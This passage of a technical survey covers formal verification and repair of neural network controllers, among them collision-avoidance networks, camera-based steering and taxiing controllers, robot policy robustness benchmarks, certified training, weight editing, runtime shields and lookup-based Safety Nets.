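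VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a requirement on the network alone. The envelope must permit the network's action in every state of the invariant set. If a verifier proves this, the envelope's guarantee of safety for unlimited time also applies to the network. The verifier is again checking single outputs over a bounded set of inputs. Unlike a rule such as "turn if the intruder is ahead", this requirement comes from a proof about the plant, so the check can rule out collisions. The guarantee still depends on how well the equations in that proof match the real plant.

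Envelopes usually contain squares and products, as the car example does, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which encloses the curved conditions between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Some of the verifier's counterexamples may exist only because of this approximation. To check them, Mosaic replaces the ReLU network with the linear function it computes in the region being checked and gives the original curved condition to an exact solver, which then has only a few variables to handle.

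Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict". They assumed an intruder in level flight and covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times to a near collision of 6 to 40 seconds. They proved that the two networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, which took about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. Finding the first counterexample took about 2 to 83 minutes per network, and listing all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours.

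In one of these cases, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advised descending at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which led to an avoidable near mid-air collision six seconds later.

The two proofs do not show that the whole system is safe. They leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and each new advisory determines which network runs next, so a flight can move from a safe network to an unsafe one. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they also found counterexamples for the two networks proved safe.

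Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing winds. It performed very well on average, but it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. They say they found the problem only through verification.

The method needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe. A network that leaves the envelope is not necessarily dangerous, since a looser envelope might also be safe. Network size is another limit, as the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units, slightly fewer than the 300 in each ACAS Xu network.

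## Controllers that act on camera images

Engineers can write a precondition for ACAS Xu as a range for each distance, angle and speed. But a camera image consists of thousands of brightness values, and no single one measures anything about the road or runway. "The road bends to the right" is a clear condition, but nobody knows how to write it as limits on pixel values.

### Why a box over pixels is a poor precondition

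The usual workaround is to start from one image and let every pixel vary by up to $\delta$. This is local robustness applied to images, and Ladner and colleagues still use it as their example of a competition instance.

Most images in such a box are noise. Take a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and $\delta = 0.2$. If all 128 pixels vary independently and uniformly, the standard deviation of the image's average brightness is

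$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{3 \times 128}} \approx 0.01$$

If a cloud darkens every pixel by 0.2, the resulting image is about 20 standard deviations from the typical image in the box. If it darkens every pixel by 0.21, the image is outside the box.

Movement causes even larger changes. If the camera shifts by one pixel, the edge of a white line covers pixels that used to show dark asphalt, and their brightness may change by nearly 1. A box that includes the shifted image has to let every pixel take almost any value. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that verification over the full range of pixel values always produced counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic, such as images without texture.

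Pixel boxes are still suitable for sensor noise or an attacker who alters pixels slightly, but engineers need a different set of inputs for fog, shadows or a change of position.

### Blending two images of the same place

One option is a family of images controlled by a single number. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used the CARLA driving simulator to render pairs of images from the same camera position $p$, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

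$$x_p(s) = x_p^{\text{clear}} + s\,\big(x_p^{\text{cond}} - x_p^{\text{clear}}\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The verifier now has one unknown, the strength $s$, instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and used linear bounds to bracket the steering output in each.

Four networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units, were trained to steer a car at 20 mph. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned only from clear images and the other from images in all four conditions.

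The steering tolerance comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on either side. If a car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ holds a steering error $\Delta$ for $T$ seconds, it drifts sideways by about

$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta$$

Ghalan and colleagues set $T$ to 1.85 seconds, which they fitted to their highway drives. With this value, a drift of 0.668 m corresponds to a steering error of 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of the network's steering range.

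They bounded how far the condition could move the steering from its value on the clear image at one position every 1.6 seconds. They then averaged these bounds over the whole lap and compared the result with this tolerance. For example, if the deviation lies between 0 and 0.020 at one position and between $-0.018$ and 0.002 at another, the average of the two lies between $-0.009$ and 0.011. This is within the tolerance, although each position alone exceeds it. They averaged the bounds because brief errors in opposite directions cancel out in the car's path. An earlier version of the test used the worst single image and rejected networks that drove well.

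The strength can differ at every position, so one calculation covers far more cases than anyone could test by driving. On the urban road, ten possible strengths at each of the 133 positions would give $10^{133}$ combinations. The calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The table compares these results with simulated drives at full strength. Distances are the car's largest deviation from the lane centre.

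| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | 0.40 m, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | 0.11 m, proved | 0.26 m, proved | 0.16 m, proved |
| Urban, clear images only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Urban, all conditions | 0.59 m, not proved | 0.30 m, not proved | 0.67 m, proved |

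The proof and the drive agree in 10 of 12 cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence because $T$ was fitted on that road, although the verdicts there hold for a fairly wide range of values of $T$. In the two cases that disagree, Ghalan and colleagues found actual sequences of strengths that push the average to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance, so the disagreement is not due to loose bounds. Real fog is patchy, but these sequences choose a new worst-case strength about every 14 m.

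Violations also occurred at strengths between clear and full. For the urban network trained on clear images, the average error in fog was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 at $s = 0.41$. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength but 1.87 at $s = 0.60$, so a check at full strength alone would have missed both violations.

Ghalan and colleagues use these violations to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But the car drove with the conditions at full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance, so the intermediate strengths cannot have caused those failures. Averaging may have hidden the errors that did. An error of twice the tolerance, held for 1.85 seconds in one bend, would take the car out of its lane but add only about $2/133$, or 0.015 tolerances, to the lap average. For the same reason, proving that the average error is small does not prove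 that the car stays in its lane. The urban network that passed in low sun used up the entire margin when it drove. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the intermediate strengths.

A blend can also differ from the real condition. In a standard model of fog, the share of light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance. Suppose 90% gets through from a nearby line and 10% from a distant one. A half-strength blend raises these figures to 95% and 55%, but fog half as dense would raise them to 95% and 32%, so the blend shows the distant road too clearly. Ghalan and colleagues tried a fog formula instead, but their network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog. They left out rain because CARLA renders it partly at random.

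### A generator in front of the controller

Blending covers only the positions where engineers have rendered images. A generative model can produce an image for any position, and a verifier can analyse it together with the controller. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a small aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. The controller reads an 8-by-16 greyscale image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$. A simple formula, $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$, then gives the steering angle. The verification has five steps:

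1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with known $p$ and $\theta$.
2. Train a generator that turns $p$, $\theta$ and two latent variables into an image. The latent variables represent whatever else changes the picture, such as how much of a painted dash is visible.
3. Connect the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
4. Divide the range of $p$ and $\theta$ into 16,384 cells, and bound the steering angle in each cell for all values of the latent variables.
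5. Use the equations of the plant to find which cells the aircraft can reach next, and repeat.

The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Because most verifiers could not handle its architecture, the researchers trained a plain ReLU network to copy the generator.

They proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a fairly small heading error stays on it and settles near the centreline within 16 seconds. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge pointing outwards, which probably have no room to turn. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out how much simplification the proof required. The original colour images had 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, compared with 128 in the verified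 system.

The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. One simplified generator produced only views of the runway between the dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered views of a dash. Katz, Corso and colleagues checked for such gaps by measuring the distance from every training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This measure cannot detect conditions that are also missing from the training images, such as a wet runway.

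They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from $\pm 1$ to $\pm 0.8$ after their first verification results showed that the generator often distorted images near the limits. The narrower range barely changed the distances to the training images, so the change seems reasonable. But choosing the range after seeing the results carries the same risk as excusing a counterexample after seeing it.

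Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state the assumption about the generator explicitly. Let $h(s,\omega)$ be the real image in state $s$ and surroundings $\omega$, and let $g(s,z)$ be the generated image with latent variables $z$. They assume that

$$\text{for every } s \text{ and } \omega \text{ there is a } z \text{ with } \|h(s,\omega) - g(s,z)\| \le \epsilon$$

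The verifier then checks every generated image together with all images within $\epsilon$ of it. This again uses pixel boxes, but only small ones around realistic images. If the assumption holds, the boxes include every image the camera could take, so the calculated reachable set contains every state the real system can reach.

No finite collection of images can prove the assumption. Ma and colleagues say that in practice it requires enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator. They trained generators for simulated taxiing and simulated driving on 20,000 images each. For a one-tenth-scale model car, they adapted the driving generator using only 400 hand-labelled photographs.

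Their guarantee covers all values of the latent variables but only a random sample of starting states. If the verifier proves $V$ out of $N$ starts safe, then with confidence $1-\eta$ the probability that a new start is safe is at least

$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}}$$

All 2,000 sampled starts were proved safe, so this bound gives 95% confidence that at least 97.0% of starts are safe. The rule of three, which applies only when every sampled start passes, would give 99.85%. The guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps.

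A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so a range such as $\pm 0.8$ does not correspond to any definite conditions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, built a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities with stated ranges, covering conditions such as lighting. They tested their verification method on a simulated car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels and 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed:

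| Generator | Verification by | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Physical latent variables, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the 1,825 undecided cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed. The refuted cells may include starting states from which no controller could stop in time.

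The new colour generator has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier GAN. It also reproduces scenes more faithfully, scoring 0.82 for structural similarity compared with the GAN's 0.49, where 1 means identical. But the colour result required a simpler perception network, because the benchmark's own network uses attention, an operation that verifiers bound poorly. The images also come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues say no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

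### How robot policies fail when the scene changes

The networks in these proofs are far smaller than current robot controllers. A vision-language-action policy receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs robot movements. These policies build on pretrained models with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, far too many for current verifiers, so engineers rely on tests.

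The most common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in where objects start. A policy can therefore score above 90% by memorising movements. When the researchers moved the objects further or changed the task, some policies' success rates fell to zero. Policies reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, and made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. One of the stronger policies, π0.5, still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks after objects had moved, while two others scored zero.

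Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the policies they tested:

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Light | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
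| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

The four policies score within three points of each other on unchanged scenes, but their scores range from 4.3% to 59.7% after a change of camera. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, probably because its close-up view stays the same when the main camera moves.

The fairly good results for changed wording are misleading, because rewording an instruction doesn't affect a policy that ignores it. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction, policies tended to go for the soup anyway, and success fell almost to zero.

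More varied training data can correct some of these failures. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained from one viewpoint succeeded in 91.1% of ordinary tests but 16.8% of tests with a changed camera. Training on the same scenes rendered from pairs of viewpoints raised success with a changed camera to 79.8%. Also penalizing the policy for choosing different actions for the two views raised it to 87.2%, with no loss on ordinary tests. These results do not show that the policy can handle other kinds of change that are missing from its training data.

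Other recent models have improved unevenly. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 98.3% on LIBERO-Plus under changed lighting, but 69.7% under a changed camera and 66.0% from a changed starting pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for starting poses, 60.9% for cameras and 58.4% for layouts, with 87.8% overall, 2.1 points above π0.5. The overall score is inconsistent with the category scores. Weighted by the number of variants of each type that *DIVA* (2026) lists, 10,030 in all, the category scores give at most 83.4% overall, even with a perfect score for image noise. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the model was scored on a different set of variants.

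*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest test and a harder one for π0.5, ran seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and false position readings. Success rates were 79% to 97% on undisturbed tasks and 40% to 63% under disturbance. π0.5 did best, falling from 97.0% to 62.7%. Under motion blur, it kept 67% of its normal success rate at the mildest level, 36% at the middle level and 0.5% at the strongest. Testing only the mildest level would have given little warning that the policy would almost always fail at the strongest.

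All of these benchmarks measure whether the robot completes its task. A robot that fails to pick up a bottle hasn't necessarily done anything dangerous, so these figures are not rates of safety violations.

### Checking only a small part of the controller

If a network is too large to verify as a whole, engineers can verify only a part that receives a compact summary of the image. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a network from Audi that suggests where a car should drive next. They analysed only the last layers, whose inputs are features that earlier layers extract from the image. To express the condition "the road bends to the right", they trained a small additional network to recognise it from the same features.

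The limits on the features came from the ranges seen in training data from a section of German motorway. The proof applies only within these ranges, so a monitor has to warn if a feature leaves its range while the car is driving. For roads that bend to the right, it was possible to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left, but not that it never suggests going straight.

Both the proof and the monitor depend on the learned features. If the additional network fails to recognise a bend in an image, the proof does not cover that image. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the additional network did little better than chance, probably because the earlier layers had discarded the information.

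In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) avoid this dependence by giving the small part its own sensors. Their design, FEARL, has two modules. A large controller processes the images and instructions and outputs a context vector, a short list of numbers between $-1$ and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action using this vector and direct measurements such as laser distances.

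For indoor navigation, the measurements are 11 laser distances of up to 3 m, spread across the half-circle in front of the robot. Under one of the five rules, the robot must not turn left or drive forward if the three leftmost distances are all 0.2 m or less. The verifier checks each rule for every possible context vector, so if it proves a rule, the safety module will follow that rule however badly the large controller misreads the image.

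The verifier finds regions of the safety module's inputs where the rules hold. Outside them, a runtime shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The table gives the results in simulation, with figures before and after the shield was added:

| Task | Inputs certified | Success | Safety violations | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
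| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action controller | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, but the vision-language-action controller lost 12 points. Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and happened entirely before deployment.

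In 18 episodes on a real robot, the indoor system with the shield reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. With only 18 episodes, the shielded system's true collision rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

The certificate is probabilistic because the verifier samples points instead of bounding every output. The target in the simulated tasks was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. But if the robot visits some inputs ten times as often as it would under a uniform distribution, violations could occur in up to 5% of its steps.

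The certified share can also be misleading. Each indoor rule applies only when two or three neighbouring distances are all short, and together the rules cover about 1% of the possible laser readings. A certified share of 78.9% could exclude all of these readings, leaving the shield to handle every dangerous case. A thin obstacle that shortens only one distance, such as a chair leg, triggers none of the rules.

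The design also requires a sensor that measures the danger directly. Laser distances are enough to enforce a rule against driving into a wall, but not a rule against placing a glass too close to the edge of a table, which Corsi and colleagues give as an example of what their method cannot yet cover.

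## Retraining, repair and fallback when a check fails

When a check finds a counterexample, an input where the controller breaks its specification, engineers can retrain the network, edit some of its weights, or leave it alone and add a component that overrides its mistakes. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a repair must be small enough to keep the rest of the safety case valid. A safety case is the argument, including tests and proofs, that a system is safe to use. Engineers have to repeat those tests and proofs after retraining, because the network may now behave differently on any input, but adding a component leaves the results about the network itself valid.

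### Starting again with a new design

Sometimes counterexamples are so widespread that engineers do better to train a new network. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) began with an existing network that steers a small spacecraft to dock with another. It had two hidden layers of 256 units, which made verification slow, and the verifier found counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started about 0.74 m from its target, moved steadily away and turned round only after many steps.

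The researchers trained a new controller that was easier to check. They cut each hidden layer to 20 units and replaced the smooth tanh units with ReLUs, which most verifiers support. Because the straight-line distance needs a square root, they based the reward on the distance $|x| + |y|$, which is piecewise linear. From the same starting point, the new controller flew almost directly to the target.

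They then checked that, from every state in a region, either the distance $|x| + |y|$ or the speed $|\dot x| + |\dot y|$ falls by at least a fixed amount within some number of steps. Because the speed cannot go below zero, it cannot keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must eventually get closer. The verifier Marabou proved this condition in all 71 parts of a region that extends 25 m in each direction. The proofs took about three minutes per part on average, and the longest took 72 minutes.

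This guarantee does not prove that the spacecraft will dock, because a spacecraft that starts to approach may never arrive. Mandal and colleagues left the proof of docking to future work. The argument also assumes that the spacecraft stays inside the checked region. They had also made the task easier by starting training runs within 5 m of the target instead of 150 m.

### Retraining on counterexamples

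A smaller change is to keep the design, add the counterexamples to the training data with their correct outputs, and train again. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the goal as

$$\min_\theta\; J(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s\big(f_\theta(x)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $J$ measures how badly the network does its ordinary task, and $s$ is negative exactly when an output breaks the property. $X$ contains infinitely many inputs, so training cannot enforce the condition at each one separately. Engineers therefore alternate between two steps:

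1. Train the network until it meets the condition at every counterexample found so far.
2. Run the verifier again. If it finds a new counterexample, add it to the list and return to step 1. If it proves the property, stop.

The second step is necessary because correcting an error in one place can cause an error in another. The stopping-distance model continues in a straight line from 90 m at 30 m/s and is 10 m short at 40 m/s. Suppose retraining tilts the line to $90 + 7(v-30)$, which is exact at 40 m/s. At 32 m/s, the old model was off by 0.4 m, within the 1 m tolerance, but the new one is off by 1.6 m. The largest error is now 2.5 m, at 35 m/s. If a second round adds that speed as a counterexample and the network learns to bend its line there, the largest error between 30 and 40 m/s falls to 0.625 m and the model passes.

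Once the verifier proves the property for the retrained network, the property holds for every input in $X$. Engineers still have to recheck every other property, because retraining may have broken one that held before.

Boetius and colleagues proved that the repair loop always ends for linear models and single ReLU units, but found a case with unbounded inputs in which a ReLU network never passes the check. The question is still open for bounded inputs, as in the ACAS Xu properties. Boetius and colleagues also showed that the loop can run forever if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples instead of the worst ones, though arbitrary counterexamples caused no trouble in their experiments. Repairing ACAS Xu networks was consistently faster with verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample than with verifiers that searched for the worst, although it often took more rounds.

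Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, measured the overhead of such a loop. Their networks perform tasks inside computer systems and don't control physical plants. Ouroboros speeds up the loop by sampling extra training points around each counterexample. Before each full check, it also tests the network on old counterexamples, which avoids a long verification run on a network with a known fault. The table covers four of their five tasks. The main network for the fifth passed its first check.

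| Task | Ordinary training | Plain loop | Ouroboros | Test accuracy, ordinary → verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how long a program needs a block of memory | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s | 86.0% → 87.6% |
| Estimate how many results a database query returns | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s | 88.9% → 88.0% |
| Predict whether a disk will respond quickly | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s | 96.1% → 97.7% |
| Decide whether a place is in a stored list | 1 s | over 600 s | 474 s | 99.9% → 99.5% |

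Verification multiplied the training time, but no network lost more than 0.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and two improved. The disk network had to learn that a longer queue never means a faster response. This rule holds for real disks, so it probably gave the network useful information that the data alone did not.

In the last task, the ordinary network got 99.9% of test cases right but wrongly reported a match for 56.2% of places that were not in the list. The verified network did so for 2.2%, within the specified limit of 2.5%.

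A counterexample does not always come with a correct answer. If the output must stay below 10 and the network returns 20, the right output could be any number below 10. In such cases Wei and colleagues add the penalty $\max(f(x) - 10,\, 0)$ to the loss, which pulls the output down only to the limit. ACAS Xu engineers do not have this problem at the grid points, where the table gives the correct output.

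### Penalising the computed worst case

Certified training puts the verifier's bound directly into the loss:

$$L_{\text{cert}} = L + \lambda \max(0,\; U - c)$$

$L$ is the ordinary average loss, $U$ is the verifier's upper bound on the output over a whole region, $c$ is the limit in the specification, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If training brings $U$ down to $c$, the bound itself proves the property.

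The penalty can reduce accuracy because $U$ is usually higher than the true worst case. For example, the small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, has a largest output of 1. If the limit is 1.5, the network already meets the requirement, but interval arithmetic gives $U = 2$, so the penalty still applies. If training scales the output by 0.75, $U$ falls to 1.5 and the proof succeeds. But the network now returns 0.75 instead of 1 at $x = 1$, an error introduced only because the bound was loose. Linear bounds give $U = 1$, so the penalty would not have applied, but they take longer to compute and training has to compute them repeatedly.

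The evidence on speed is mixed. Wei and colleagues used both methods to train the same network, an index for 145,000 database keys. Adding counterexamples to the data produced a verified network in 4 hours, while a penalty on the bounds had not produced one after 24. In the quadrotor comparison by Li and colleagues, however, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify. The two results measure different things, since a model can be slow to train but quick to verify. The index also has only one input, the key, which makes good counterexamples easy to find.

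Training may also end with $U$ still above $c$. Vlantis and colleagues designed their method to be useful even then. They divide a robot's possible positions and orientations into cells. For each cell, they use interval arithmetic to compute a box that contains every state the robot can reach in one step. The penalty grows with the part of that box that lies outside the safe cells. If the penalty reaches zero, the robot never leaves the safe set. Otherwise, the parts of the boxes still outside the safe cells limit how large a violation can be.

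For example, suppose a cell covers positions 10 to 20 cm from a wall, and the bounds allow the robot to move up to 13 cm towards the wall in one step. The robot could then overshoot by up to 3 cm. Engineers can accept that if they have drawn every wall 5 cm thicker than it is.

This approach suits robots with little data near walls, because the penalty applies in every cell, including those that no training run visits. Vlantis and colleagues tested it on a simulated rectangular robot in an H-shaped room, with data from 500 planned routes. After 50 rounds of training, the boxes extended noticeably less beyond the safe area. Smaller cells give more precision, but halving the width of the smallest ones can multiply the worst-case number of subdivision steps by eight. The guarantee also covers only a single step, so an overshoot of 3 cm could grow if the next action continued in the same direction.

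### Editing the weights

Engineers can also change selected weights directly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* defines this as the problem of deciding whether changing at most $k$ weights can make a network meet its property. This is probably harder in general than finding a counterexample, because checking a proposed edit requires a full verification that no counterexample remains.

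*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) avoids much of this difficulty by turning the repair into a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. The small network shows how. Suppose its output must not exceed 0.9, and engineers may change the two output weights:

$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The function is one straight line from $-1$ to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so its largest value must occur at $-1$, 0 or 1. Checking those three points therefore proves the property for every input from $-1$ to 1. The requirement becomes $w_1 \le 0.9$ and $w_2 \le 0.9$, and the smallest change that meets it sets both weights to 0.9.

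Editing an earlier layer would also move the bends and the points to check, so the method keeps two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which units are active, which keeps the bends in place, and the edited copy computes the values.

On an ACAS Xu network, this method repaired regions in under 30 seconds by checking more than 150,000 such points. An earlier method had repaired only three single inputs in a few days. But Boetius and colleagues note that the newer method works only for two-dimensional inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a repaired region is a two-dimensional slice of the input space. For example, the distance and angle might vary while the heading and both speeds stay fixed. In that case, the guarantee no longer applies if either speed changes slightly.

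An edit can also change outputs that were already correct. In the small example, the output at $x = 0.5$ drops from 0.5 to 0.45. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) proposes local repairs, which leave the network unchanged away from the fault. In the example, subtracting $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 0.9)$ from the original output would be a local repair. The output would still equal the distance from zero up to 0.9 and would stay at 0.9 beyond that. This repair would add two units to the network.

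A repair that only just meets its limit can fail on a real computer. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) warns that a proof with no margin may not hold for the running program, because its proofs use exact fractions while networks run on rounded numbers. For example, the 64-bit number nearest to 0.9 is slightly larger than 0.9, so the repaired network exceeds its limit at $x = 1$ by about $2 \times 10^{-17}$. Engineers can avoid this by requiring a margin larger than any rounding error.

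A repair can also fail when the network runs in a lower-precision number format. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model wrote weight edits for networks that either plan a clinical request automatically or escalate it. The edits removed all 16 flaws the model had detected and left accuracy at 99.995% or higher. But every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number in the usual format is 65,504. In nearly all of these cases, the score overflowed and the network stopped escalating anything, which reduced its accuracy to 24.8%. Ordinary retraining took about three seconds and repaired all 18 networks in the study. For networks that small, editing has little advantage over retraining, and in either case engineers should check the network in the number format it will run in.

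### Shields

Engineers can leave the network unchanged and restrict where it operates, for instance to a narrower speed range, but they cannot restrict what other aircraft do. A shield checks every action before it reaches the plant and replaces any unsafe one. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes deriving this check from a proof about the plant, such as the proof behind a control envelope.

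The car in the earlier example is 50 m behind another and closing at 20 m/s. Its controller sets its braking once a second, up to a maximum of 5 m/s², and its envelope requires at least about 2.4 m/s². If the network chooses 1 m/s², the shield brakes harder. A simpler shield that checked only for a collision within the next second would allow the network's choice. After that second, the car would be 30.5 m behind and, even at full braking, would need 36.1 m to stop closing, so no later action could prevent a crash.

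A shield based on an envelope guarantees safety as long as the plant follows the equations and the sensors are accurate. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. But the shield has to run at every step, and its replacement action may be poor for the task.

Wei and colleagues give three reasons for training a compliant network instead of overriding a faulty one. Some requirements, such as never leaving a job waiting forever in a scheduler, cannot be written as rules about single decisions. Checking each output also takes time, which may cancel the speed advantage of using a network. And engineers have to keep the rules consistent with the network whenever either changes. This upkeep is a problem for rules written around one network's known faults, but much less so for an envelope, which is derived from the plant.

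Verification can reduce how often a shield has to act. In the robot design by Corsi and colleagues, the shield checks actions only outside the region the verifier has certified. On the real robot, 22.9% of the input volume was uncertified, but the shield was active in only 7.8% of steps.

Corsi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance the shield can cost:

$$\text{loss} \le T\,\bar d\,\mu\,R_{\max}$$

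Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\mu$ is the uncertified share of the inputs, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return per episode, and $\bar d$ measures how much the robot's visits concentrate on certain inputs. It is 1 if the visits are even and larger otherwise. They cite this limit to explain why shielding reduced performance so little in their experiments. But for indoor navigation with the custom controller, $T = 500$ and $\mu = 0.211$, so the limit is at least 105 times the highest possible return, far more than the robot could lose. Success fell by only 1.8 percentage points in that task because the robot rarely proposed an unsafe action outside the certified region, which could not have been predicted from the certified volume alone.

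Mitsch suggests reducing interventions during training instead. The shield's check can also measure how far an action is from being unsafe, and adding this margin to the reward teaches the controller to avoid actions that would trigger the shield. The paper describes a framework and reports no experiments.

### Safety Nets

Most engineers have no list of correct actions, but for collision avoidance the table gives one at every grid point. A Safety Net uses it to correct the network by lookup. Christensen and colleagues built one for HCAS, which gives turn advisories, and one for VCAS, which gives climb and descent advisories:

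1. Train the networks on the whole table.
2. Run them at every grid point and compare their advisories with the table's.
3. Store every point where the two differ, together with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, round the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point and look for it among the stored exceptions. If it is there, issue the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, because a worse network needs more stored exceptions. Training therefore affects only the size of the system. Networks trained to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for all others had a median error rate at least ten times lower than networks trained to reproduce the table's scores, especially when the networks were small. ReLU networks also needed fewer exceptions than LeakyReLU or GELU networks.

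| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement of the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory on a workstation processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

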